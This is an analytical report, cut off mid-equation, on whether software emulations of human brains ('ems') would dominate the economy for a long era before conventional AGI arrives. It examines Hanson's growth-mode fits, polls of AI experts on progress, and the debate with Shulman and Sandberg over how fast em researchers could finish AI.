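# Whether human-like digital minds will have a long era before alien machine intelligence, and what that means for planning

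## The question and the terms it uses

If computers eventually do most of the work that people do now, the minds in the software could at first be much like human minds, or they could be strange from the start. In an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and a book, *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale may well be software copies of human brains, and that these copies would do most of the world's work for a substantial era before anything stranger overtook them. The question is whether he is right, and how long such an era would last.

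The answer affects what people can usefully do now. Brain copies could fit into existing jobs, firms and cities, and keep those institutions going. Hanson therefore argued in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that people alive today would have more influence over the future if an era of such copies came before unfamiliar machines than if the machines came first.

### Emulations

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a computer model from the scan that behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) supplied the framework that researchers still use. The method would copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it" (Sandberg, 2013, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*), and much of the case for an era of brain copies depends on that possibility.

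Hanson explained the idea to Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a fresh version. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged, knowing nothing about how it works. To do the same for a brain, engineers would need three things:

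- a model, for each type of brain cell, of how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state
- a scan fine enough to show which cells a brain has and how they connect
- computers cheap enough to run the whole assembly

They would not need to know what any circuit in the brain is for.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes emulation from imitation using the example of a model built from a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the stored memory itself, or report that there is none. The report counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

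Hanson calls a working emulation of a particular human brain an "em". He counts an emulation as working if its overall responses are close enough to the original's that one could talk with it and persuade it to do a useful job. An em era is a period in which ems do most of the world's work, after humans have done so and before any other kind of mind does.

### Conventional AI and AGI

The alternative to the em is conventional AI, meaning AI that engineers build without copying a particular brain. Today they mostly use machine learning, in which a program learns its abilities from data. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a conventional AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can.

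Other writers define AGI differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and check for it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI also agreed with Microsoft to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human thought is not really general and that nobody can measure performance on an endless list of tasks.

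These disagreements affect any claim about whether ems or AGI will come first, and by how much. A system could pass an examination for educated adults and still be a poor employee. The work-based definition is more relevant to the length of an em era, because ems lose their jobs when employers can get the same work done better or more cheaply without them.

### What it means to dominate

In *Human Legacies*, Hanson uses "dominate" fairly narrowly, to describe whoever does most of the work and makes most of the concrete decisions that require a detailed understanding of the situation. He measures dominance by who receives the money the economy spends on getting tasks done. By that measure, humans were still far ahead of machines when he wrote.

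Ems could dominate in this sense while owning little and ruling nothing. Even if machines did nearly all the work, humans might still choose broad policies and hold much of the wealth. Someone who says that ems would "take over" could mean that they would do the work, own the wealth, or rule, but only doing the work is part of the definition of an em era.

### Human-like and alien as a scale

A human-like digital mind is a software mind with motives, abilities and ways of thinking near the human range. An alien machine intelligence has motives or ways of thinking far outside that range. Many possible minds fall between the two, and a mind can be human-like in one respect and alien in another.

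The first difference between ems and programmed AI is their motives. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write whatever goals they like into a program, whereas ems inherit human desires, including ones that no longer serve a purpose. Ems' motives would therefore start close to ours, but they might not stay that way. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected competition to favour copies with attitudes that few people now hold. These copies would value life even when it is hard or short, and would regard the end of a recently made copy as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

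The typical em would have human abilities but would resemble an exceptional person more than an average one. Hanson pointed out in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), that firms would scan the smartest and most conscientious workers they could find. Ems could also run much faster than a biological brain. An AGI might match human abilities overall but have quite different strengths.

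An em works internally as a brain does, and a poor understanding of brains would help to keep it that way. Hanson assumes in his book that brains are still poorly understood when ems arrive, so engineers can make a limited set of tweaks but cannot usefully reorganise a mind. Once they learn to reorganise minds, ems may begin to move outside the range of human minds, even if conventional AI has made no progress.

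The last dimension is social habits. Ems would fall in love, argue and gossip. Hanson expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those for art, sex and parenting. He expects the most deeply rooted traits to last longest. These are the traits that support dealings with others, those that embody shared standards, and those that humans share with most mammals.

Holden Karnofsky also treats likeness as a matter of degree. His essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, on the blog Cold Takes, uses "digital people" both for uploaded minds just like ours and for entities that differ from us in many ways but that we could still think of as descendants of humanity. So an em era and an era of human-like minds need not coincide. Ems could become less like us while still doing most of the work. A conventional AI, built without scanning a brain, could turn out human-like in its motives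 and manners, and then human-like minds could dominate with no ems at all.

### Three clocks

People who agree on every fact about an em era could still disagree about whether it was long, because its length can be measured in calendar time, subjective time or economic doublings. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, which equals calendar time multiplied by the speed at which the mind runs. Economic doublings are the number of times the world economy doubles during the era, which equals the era's calendar length divided by the time the economy takes to double.

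Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it lives about 83 years in one calendar month. Suppose the era lasts twelve months and the economy doubles every month, which is roughly the rate he expects. The typical em would live through about 1,000 years in that time. The economy would double twelve times and grow to 4,096 times its original size. At the present pace of about fifteen years per doubling, that much growth would take 180 years.

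In Klein's interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that the era may last only "a year or two", and elsewhere he describes it as holding millennia of history. These claims are consistent because the first refers to calendar time and the second to time as ems experience it. The same difference explains his remark that the em world would seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours does to us. If the economy doubles every month, the typical em experiences about 83 years per doubling, compared with our fifteen.

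Subjective time has no single value, because ems can run at different speeds. The 2012 talk describes ems running at 16 times human speed, who live a year in about 22 days, and ems running at 16 million times human speed, who live a year in two seconds. Hanson's first essay avoided this problem by timing the era at whatever speed most uploads ran. In his analysis, the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so the hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed. A long subjective era is therefore not evidence that ems did more work in it, and Hanson says that fast minds alone should not much increase growth.

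Each clock suits a different purpose. Calendar time matters to biological humans who want to know how long they have to prepare or react. Subjective time matters for whatever changes at the pace of lived experience, such as careers, customs and political orders. Doublings measure how much the economy has changed, and Hanson's case for a long em era is strongest when the era is measured in doublings.

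### The world of *The Age of Em*

In the book, Hanson assumes that ems have become cheap, markets are competitive and regulation is light, then applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out the early em era in detail. Most of his results follow from the ease of copying ems. An employer can train one em for a job and then make a million trained copies. As long as a worker earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another, so wages fall. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Employers can all hire copies of the same outstanding worker, so most wages go to copies of about a thousand original people. He calls the copies of one person a clan. Most em work is done by "spurs", copies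 that carry out a task of perhaps an hour and then end, or retire to a much slower and cheaper existence.

In Hanson's scenario, ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where most of them work and relax in virtual reality. Biological humans live elsewhere and cannot earn wages, because an em will do any job for less. They live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total grows very fast because the economy doubles every few weeks. A person without assets, insurance or charity would still be in serious trouble. Hanson hopes ems would leave humans in peace because both would rely on the same institutions, which is much the same reason working people today rarely rob pensioners. He offers this as a baseline for working out variations, and told Horgan that any scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves a book. Karnofsky, whose own essay owes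 much to Hanson's work, finds it overly specific in many places and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with it.

### From the essay to the book

Most of the argument was in place by 1994, when Hanson called the copied minds "uploads". He had worked in AI research for nine years, and he started from the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is among the hardest tasks people face. In that case, computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone could write human-level software for them. Human labour would stay valuable in the meantime, and anyone who could copy a worker could sell a great deal of it.

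He illustrated the consequences with an imaginary contract lawyer, already an upload, who is offered a loan to pay for a copy of herself. She accepts because the copy could earn a lawyer's wages, repay the loan and still find its life worth living. Most uploads might refuse, but only a few need to reason as she does. They keep copying themselves until the pay of contract lawyers falls to the lowest level that any one capable upload will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that upload. The copying lowers wages, produces many copies of a small number of people and steadily selects among values.

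In the essay, Hanson also wrote that the era would end when either human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost or people learned enough about the brain to alter minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts. He gave no calendar estimate, remarking only that the era might be long for those living through it at high speed. His 2012 talk covered only an early period in which an em is a sealed box that people can use or leave alone. The book kept that restriction and added the numbers. It does not cover later eras in which "more unusual intelligent beings" may dominate, in the words of a review by the blogger Bayesian Investor.

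### What a long em era requires

Four claims have to hold together:

1. Ems are feasible. Scans, cell models and computers must all become good enough, and the resulting model must be able to do useful work.
2. Ems arrive before AGI. Otherwise they enter a labour market in which conventional AI can already do nearly everything they could offer.
3. Ems are cheap enough to compete. They have to undercut human workers, and also any conventional AI that can do part of the same job.
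4. Ems stay ahead of conventional AI for many doublings. Hanson's book assumes that conventional AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, and that the em economy will double many times before it gets there.

The second and fourth claims both depend on the judgement that conventional AI is very hard and advances slowly, so evidence of fast progress in AI counts against both. The first claim concerns neuroscience and computing, and could be true even if the other three are false. The following sections test each claim, starting with the pattern in economic history that Hanson uses to estimate the era's length.

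## What past economic eras suggest about the length of an em era

Hanson's estimate of "a year or two" comes from economic history. He argues that the economy grew at a fairly steady rate in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, and that each rate was far above the one before. If the next era differs from ours by about as much as ours differs from the farming era, we can calculate its growth rate and length.

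### The three eras

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses 54 estimates of world product (the total value of what people produce) going back to two million BC. The figures here are from the May 2000 revision. Nobody measured output for most of this period, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, since most people before modern times lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones.

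He then looked for a few exponential curves, each with a constant doubling time, that together would reproduce the series. A plain sum of four curves fitted with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he tried a more flexible way of combining two modes of growth, x and y:

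(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson preferred this version, which needed only three curves and had an average error of 1.7%. In it, farming replaced foraging quite sharply (a = 2.4), which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. Industry came in slowly (a = 0.094), perhaps because farming and industry helped each other.

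The table sets that preferred fit beside the rounder doubling times in *The Age of Em*.

| Era | Doubling time (book) | Doubling time (paper) | Speed-up over the previous mode (paper) | Length (paper) | Doublings of output (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150 times | about 2 million years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 909 years | about 250 times | about 6,900 years | 7.6 |
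| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140 times | still under way | more than 9.2 |

For foraging and farming, the last column is the era's length divided by its doubling time. For example, 6,900 years of farming at 909 years per doubling gives 7.6 doublings.

The foraging speed-up is relative to animal evolution, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson includes this as a reference point and grants that brain size is not economic output. The fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy actually doubles about every 15 years. The difference arises because the shift from farming to industry is so slow in this fit that industry only becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, and growth is still speeding up towards the 6.3-year doubling time.

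Hanson argues that the jumps happen because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the book he suggests that how innovations spread matters most. Foragers spread them through culture instead of genes, farmers through denser settlement and longer trade routes, and industrial societies through networks of specialists who talk to one another.

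### From the pattern to "a year or two"

Dividing the economy's present doubling time by an earlier speed-up gives an estimate of the next doubling time. In the book's figures, growth sped up 250-fold between foraging and farming (250,000 ÷ 1,000) and 67-fold between farming and industry (1,000 ÷ 15). Dividing the present 15 years by these speed-ups gives 22 days and 82 days. The paper's preferred fit starts from 6.3 years, and its three speed-ups give 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In the book, Hanson settles on a doubling time of less than a month.

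The era's length can be estimated by multiplying its doubling time by the typical number of doublings, which the book puts at seven to ten for each past era. Seven doublings of 22 days take about five months, and ten doublings of 82 days take about two and a quarter years. "A year or two" is in the upper part of that range. It does not quite match a doubling time of less than a month, because ten doublings would then take less than ten months, but Hanson is rounding freely and says he is extrapolating from a handful of data points.

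The year or two begins only once the economy reaches its new growth rate. The book allows roughly five years for growth to speed up from today's rate, so the transition might take longer than the era that follows. In the paper's worked example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson also notes that the eras have held broadly similar numbers of people, about 20 billion since 1750 and perhaps 50 to 100 billion in the farming era. This is hard to use as a check on the em era because most ems would be short-lived spurs, and the total depends on whether each copy counts as a person.

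Hanson also bases his estimated doubling time of a few weeks on how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods. This gives some independent support for fast growth in an economy that can manufacture its workers, but it doesn't help estimate how many doublings the era would contain.

### How firm the numbers are

Small differences in method change the estimate a lot. The table below applies the same multiplication to each set of figures in the paper and the book.

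| Basis | Next doubling time | Number of doublings | Length of next era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, preferred fit | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 7.6 to 8.9 | 10 to 20 weeks |
| Book, round figures | 22 to 82 days | 7 to 10 | 5 months to 2¼ years |
| Paper, sum of four curves | 0.05 to 4 years | 3.2 to 8.7 | 2 months to 35 years |
| Paper, slow case | 2 years | 20 | 40 years |

The paper's two fits describe the past about equally well, yet one gives an era of a few months and the other allows decades. The difference comes mostly from the 58-year curve. If it counts as a separate mode, some past speed-ups were only fourfold or fifteenfold, and the next one might be too. The estimate also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 draft, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests"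 a doubling time measured in days.

The number of doublings per era is the weaker of the two regularities, because the industrial era doesn't fit it. Industry has already produced more doublings of output than foraging or farming did. With only as many as they had, the industrial era would have ended in 1976 or 1996, as Hanson acknowledges. He can make the rule fit by counting only the doublings that happen after a growth mode becomes dominant, which moves the end of the industrial era to 2067 or 2075. But the rule is a poor guide to the length of an em era, since it rests on only two completed eras and has to be redefined to fit the third.

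Hanson also tested his method using only data up to 1900. The preferred fit put industry's eventual doubling time at 6.4 years, almost exactly the same as with the full data. But it put the date at which industry would dominate at 2060, forty years later than with the full data, and so forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century when actual growth was 37-fold. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than timing, and the length of an era is a question of timing.

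The early data are also thin. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates, ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one per 220,000 years, so these two estimates almost entirely determine the foraging row of the table. An earlier draft, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, fitted another version of De Long's series. There, a mode that doubled every 1.37 million years gave way to one that doubled every 130,000 years, a speed-up of about ten, far below a hundred.

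In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He still uses his model to predict that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites archaeological work that supports this. However, one would expect roughly the same long acceleration if there were no separate eras.

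### Models without eras

Several economists have fitted the same history with one continuous acceleration. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built on Kremer's model. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

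growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population. Roodman added random shocks to the model and estimated B at 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC.

With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World product last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If that doubling was on trend, the next should take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and output would become infinite after 41 years, in 2060. The fitted model's median date is earlier, 2047, because the economy has lately grown more slowly than the model predicts. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reads the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable and could rise enormously, most plausibly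 through AI, or could collapse. He does not take it literally.

In a model like this, the growth record contains no eras with measurable lengths. Ems might still do most of the world's work for a time, but the number of doublings in past eras would not help predict how many would occur during that time. The doublings would also go by faster. Ten doublings take ten months at a steady one-month doubling time, but about three months if the first takes one month and each later one takes 68% as long as the one before.

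Researchers still dispute which kind of model fits better. In Hanson's comparison, four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for a continuously accelerating curve. But the exponentials were expected to fit better because they have eight adjustable numbers and the accelerating curve has two or three. Roodman's test is more telling because it counts against his own model, and it suggests that the nineteenth century was a break with the past. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the runs. The same exercise gave similar results for 1870 and 1913, while growth since 1990 has been unusually slow by the model's standards.

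Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes, and in a comment on Garfinkel's review of the evidence he gives real weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He objects that Hanson's model, a sum of exponentials, lacks a compact theory. Taken literally, he says, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, were already present two million years ago.

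He also notes that Hanson's reasoning applies to eras after the next one. If the next era lasts 20 weeks, another 150-fold speed-up would produce a successor that went through as many doublings in about a day. Hanson agrees that physical limits must end the series within a few decades, so the pattern has to fail at some point. Nothing in the growth record shows that it will hold for exactly one more step.

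*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), the review Roodman was answering, casts doubt on both kinds of model. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and judged that a one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the data after 1500 badly, even though those are the most reliable data available.

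The alternative Garfinkel finds most likely poses a different problem for Hanson. On this view, foraging, farming and industrial societies really did differ, and each had a rough ceiling on how fast it could grow, but growth below that ceiling was irregular. The eras would then be real but have no characteristic doubling time to extrapolate.

Research on productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, raises doubts about steady growth within the industrial era too. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, had found that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, whereas Hanson has a single industrial transition. An em economy might not follow this pattern, since Hanson expects it to grow mainly by making more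 ems and only secondarily by innovation.

The history is therefore reasonable evidence that growth could speed up again by a large factor, but much weaker evidence that an em era would last a year or two rather than a few months or a few decades.

### Whether ems would be the source

Even a perfect record of past growth could not show that ems would bring about the next era. Hanson's paper says little about the cause. It mentions computers that substitute for most human labour, which could be either ems or conventional AI, and notes that other writers expect still faster growth from mature nanotechnology. The book makes two separate guesses, that machines able to replace workers will bring about the next era and that the first such machines will be ems. The growth pattern is evidence only about how fast the economy would grow in that era and how long the era would last. If conventional AI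 starts the next era, it could last exactly as long as Hanson predicts without including an em era.

An em era might also differ in length from the era of growth that ems began. Conventional AI could take over the work halfway through without changing how fast the economy doubles, or growth could jump to a still faster mode while ems continue to do most of the work. In both of the transitions in Hanson's economic data, growth sped up while humans continued to do the work, first as foragers, then as farmers, then in industry. The data contain no case of one kind of mind replacing another as the main workforce, which is the event that would end an em era. To judge when that might happen, Hanson relies on a separate estimate of how far conventional AI still has to go.

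## The economic argument for a long em era, and the objections

Hanson estimates how far conventional AI still has to go by asking researchers how far it has already come.

### A poll and an extrapolation

In 2012 Hanson attended a conference on uncertainty in AI, his old specialty, and asked people who had worked in the field for twenty years how far it had come in that time towards human-level ability. He reported in *AI Progress Estimate* that they roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10% of the distance. He kept asking senior researchers the same question until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for language. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said that in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling)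 programs had already reached human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked everyone to judge their field as people had conceived it at the start of the period, because with hindsight one can always redefine a field around whatever went well.

A field that covers 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years would need 200 to 400 years to get there at that pace. Hanson treats this as the time for a typical subfield, and thinks broadly capable AI would take longer because it needs most of the subfields. When surveys ask directly for a date, researchers have typically given one about forty years away. Hanson trusts the longer estimate more, since people should know the recent past of their own specialty better than the future of the whole field.

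Hanson then converts years into economic doublings. Three centuries at fifteen years per doubling is 20 doublings. In his view, the economy today doubles when people's abilities have doubled on average across all sectors, and AI advances alongside everything else. If AI keeps the same rate of progress relative to economic growth, it needs 20 more economic doublings, whether they take three centuries or twenty months.

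Suppose ems arrive when conventional AI is halfway to human-level ability. The economy must then double ten more times, which takes ten months if it doubles monthly. Hanson describes this as at least ten subjective centuries, because he expects typical ems to run fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during each doubling. At 1,000 times human speed, ten months would be about 830 subjective years.

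The halfway point is a round-number assumption. Hanson expects ems within roughly a century. If ems took the full century and AI took 200, 300 or 400 years, about 7, 13 or 20 doublings would remain.

### The argument as a formula

Hanson makes the argument in words, but it reduces to a short formula for the length of the em era in doublings, N:

N = R / (a × s)

- R is the AI progress still needed when ems arrive, measured in doublings at today's rates. If AI would need another 150 years at the present pace, R is 10.
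- a is the speed of AI research relative to other innovation, compared with today. If ems make AI research advance twice as fast as before relative to everything else, a is 2.
- s is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation. The rest comes from making more of what already exists, including more ems.

Each time the em economy doubles, innovation in general advances *s* times as much as it does when the economy doubles today, and AI advances *a* times as much as innovation in general. The number of doublings needed is therefore *R* / (*a* × *s*). The table shows several cases, assuming that the economy doubles every month and the typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed.

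| Case | R | a | s | Doublings (N) | Calendar time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's baseline | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| Ems double the relative speed of AI research | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Half of growth comes from making more ems | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years |
| Ems speed AI research a hundredfold | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 days | 8 years |
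| AI is nearly finished when ems arrive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 weeks | 40 years |
| AGI is already there | 0 or less | any | any | none | none | none |

Hanson thinks ems could not achieve an a as high as 2. He also thinks much of an em economy's growth could come from making more ems, which would lower s and lengthen the era. If a were 2 and s were 0.5, the two changes would cancel out, and the era would still last ten doublings.

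The growth rate does not appear in the formula, so anything that speeds up all innovation equally makes AGI arrive sooner on the calendar but after the same number of doublings. This is Hanson's answer to the objection that clever, fast ems would speed up innovation in general.

The cases with N below one are hardly eras. Half a doubling makes the economy 41% larger, so if humans went on producing as much as before, ems would account for less than a third of output when AGI arrived. Ems would produce most of the output only if they displaced human workers very quickly. The calendar times for these cases are also misleading, because the economy would need some years to reach monthly doubling, and the first half-doubling could take most of that time.

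If R is zero or negative, there is no em era, because AGI arrives at the same time as ems or before them.

### How much weight the poll can bear

Hanson's value for R rests on conversations with about fifteen people. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2016 review of expert surveys that he had not chosen them by any objective criterion. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked a larger sample almost the same question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated both sets of answers in the same way. The last column below adds the value of R that each result would imply if ems arrived in 2116, a century after Hanson's book.

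| Whose answers | Number of people | Median date for human-level AI | Doublings left (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | about 15 | 2392 | 18 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 2162 | 3 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 2106 | none |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 | none |

Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he had asked only people with twenty years' experience. That explains part of the gap between the two surveys, but even the answers from the eight veterans in the larger survey implied a much earlier date than those from his respondents. Seniority may also bias the extrapolation. If most of a field's progress came recently, someone who joined five years ago has seen a faster average pace than someone who joined twenty-five years ago. If the recent pace continues, the newcomer's figure is the better guide to the future.

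In 2016 Hanson wrote that the experts he surveyed had typically seen no noticeable acceleration in progress. By AI Impacts' count, four of them had seen progress speed up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing. All four who reported acceleration answered in May 2014 or later, and three of them placed it in the few years before they answered. So Hanson's summary fits the early answers better than the later ones. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents reported acceleration.

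AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists reasons why extrapolated progress and direct forecasts might disagree. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI before the rest catch up, in which case extrapolating from the typical subfield would be misleading. They may also report progress as a fraction of what remains, and not think of steady exponential growth in that fraction as acceleration.

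Linear extrapolation is especially risky when progress depends on resources that grow exponentially. A fund that doubles every ten years reaches a tenth of its target only 33 years before it reaches the whole, even if the first tenth took two centuries. AI research has depended on computing power, which grows about a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubles every two. If each further 5 to 10% of the distance needed another thousandfold increase, three centuries of progress would take 10^45 times as much computing, far more than computers like today's could do with all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Either AI is impossible in practice, or the last 90% of the distance takes much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. The second is easier to believe, since evolution produced human brains without anything like that much computation.

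Hanson could reply that computing power doesn't limit AI progress. But R would then depend on how often researchers have important new ideas, which one can hardly predict from a poll about past percentages.

### Whether copied researchers would finish AI at once

Even people who accept a large R often expect a short em era, because ems could do AI research. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in 2008 in an exchange of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson had described firms racing to build ems, and then an em economy settling into steady, fast growth. He thought researchers in that economy would find the easy improvements to minds first. From his experience of AI, he expected the rest to be "very hard to crack", though he added that such a rich society might manage it.

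Shulman asked when conventional AI would arrive in this scenario. An em could study for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He doubted that such a group would fail to write a superhuman AI within a month, especially if its members were as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and had working emulations to experiment on.

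Hanson has answered a more extreme version of this argument. Suppose AI has had a thousand average researchers, and ems supply a million researchers who are each a hundred times as good and run at a million times human speed. The new group does a hundred billion times as much research, and three centuries of work take a tenth of a second. Hanson has several objections:

- Speed costs money. The group would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. If the em economy began with the equivalent of a billion, it would have to double ten times before it reached a trillion, even if every em then worked on AI.
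- Any field that does not depend heavily on slow physical processes could use the same method. Other innovation would speed up too, so a would rise only modestly.
- A researcher who has published a hundred times as much as her colleagues owes some of that to luck and circumstances. Copies of her younger self, assigned to other problems, would not all do as well.
- Extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Where economists have measured the effect, Hanson says, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many make it about ten times as fast.
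- Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and advances in one field depend on advances in others.

The first objection works well against the extreme version but is weaker against Shulman's group. That group would cost about as much as a billion ems at human speed, or 0.1% of an economy with a trillion ems, and Hanson expects the em population to grow quickly into the trillions.

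The square-root rule alone is not enough to make the era long either. Shulman's group would supply a million times the effort of a thousand ordinary researchers, so under the rule AI would advance a thousand times as fast as it does today. If *R* is 10, the remaining 150 years of work would take 55 days, which is fewer than two doublings in an economy that doubles monthly. Other innovation in that economy runs about 180 times as fast as today, so *a* would be about 5.6.

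The answer depends heavily on how many people already work on AI, because copies add proportionally less to a larger field. If AI already had 100,000 researchers, Shulman's group would advance it only a hundred times as fast as today and would need eighteen months, longer than Hanson's whole baseline era.

Much therefore depends on Hanson's claim that innovation comes mostly from outside formal research. He argues that if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries would be investing far too little in research, and those that spent more would grow much faster. The data show no strong relation between research spending and growth, though he grants that studies vary. This is limited evidence, because countries can use discoveries made elsewhere. Research could be very productive for the world even if the countries that pay for it grow no faster than others.

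The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, checked the book's source for diminishing returns to research funding and found a study of how government spending on agricultural research affects crop yields. The study does not cover private research, which he says often has larger effects, or any field resembling AI. He considers this weak support for so surprising a claim. His criticism of the book is fair, but Hanson's broader case for diminishing returns also draws on ordinary economics, which gives good reason to expect them but no way to tell how steep they would be in AI.

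### Bottlenecks that speed could remove

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the common argument that human-level AI would arrive within two decades after computers as powerful as a brain became cheap. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, suggested that software could delay AI for much longer. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks, or steps that must happen one after another. Important ideas are rare, experiments take time, and ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten.

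This supports Hanson's view that more researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. But ems can also be run faster, which is different from adding more of them. A thousand ems who each live ten subjective years have ten years to build on one another's ideas, even if only a few days pass outside. Hanson says that doubling researchers' speed would do little more than doubling their number. He would be right if experiments were the main constraint, because even the fastest ems would have to wait for results. If the main constraint is thinking time, fast ems would remove much of that constraint.

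Another of Sandberg's conclusions weakens Hanson's first objection. If software is the last obstacle to AI, computers keep improving while researchers work on it, so when they succeed there is enough hardware to run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately. Sandberg calls this a hardware overhang and notes that it applies to emulations too. If neuroscience were the slow part of building an em, the first successful emulation would arrive when cheap computing was already plentiful. The em economy would not need to double many times before it could afford a huge research staff.

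A long em era is therefore most plausible if ems become affordable gradually, as hardware improves. Shulman and Sandberg's argument also implies that the era could end abruptly, because if AGI software arrived long after the hardware needed to run it, many copies could be running on the first day.

### Self-improving research

Shulman also described a feedback loop in the 2008 debate. Let K be the accumulated research on making emulations efficient, h the hardware available and e the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

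rate of growth of K = h × e

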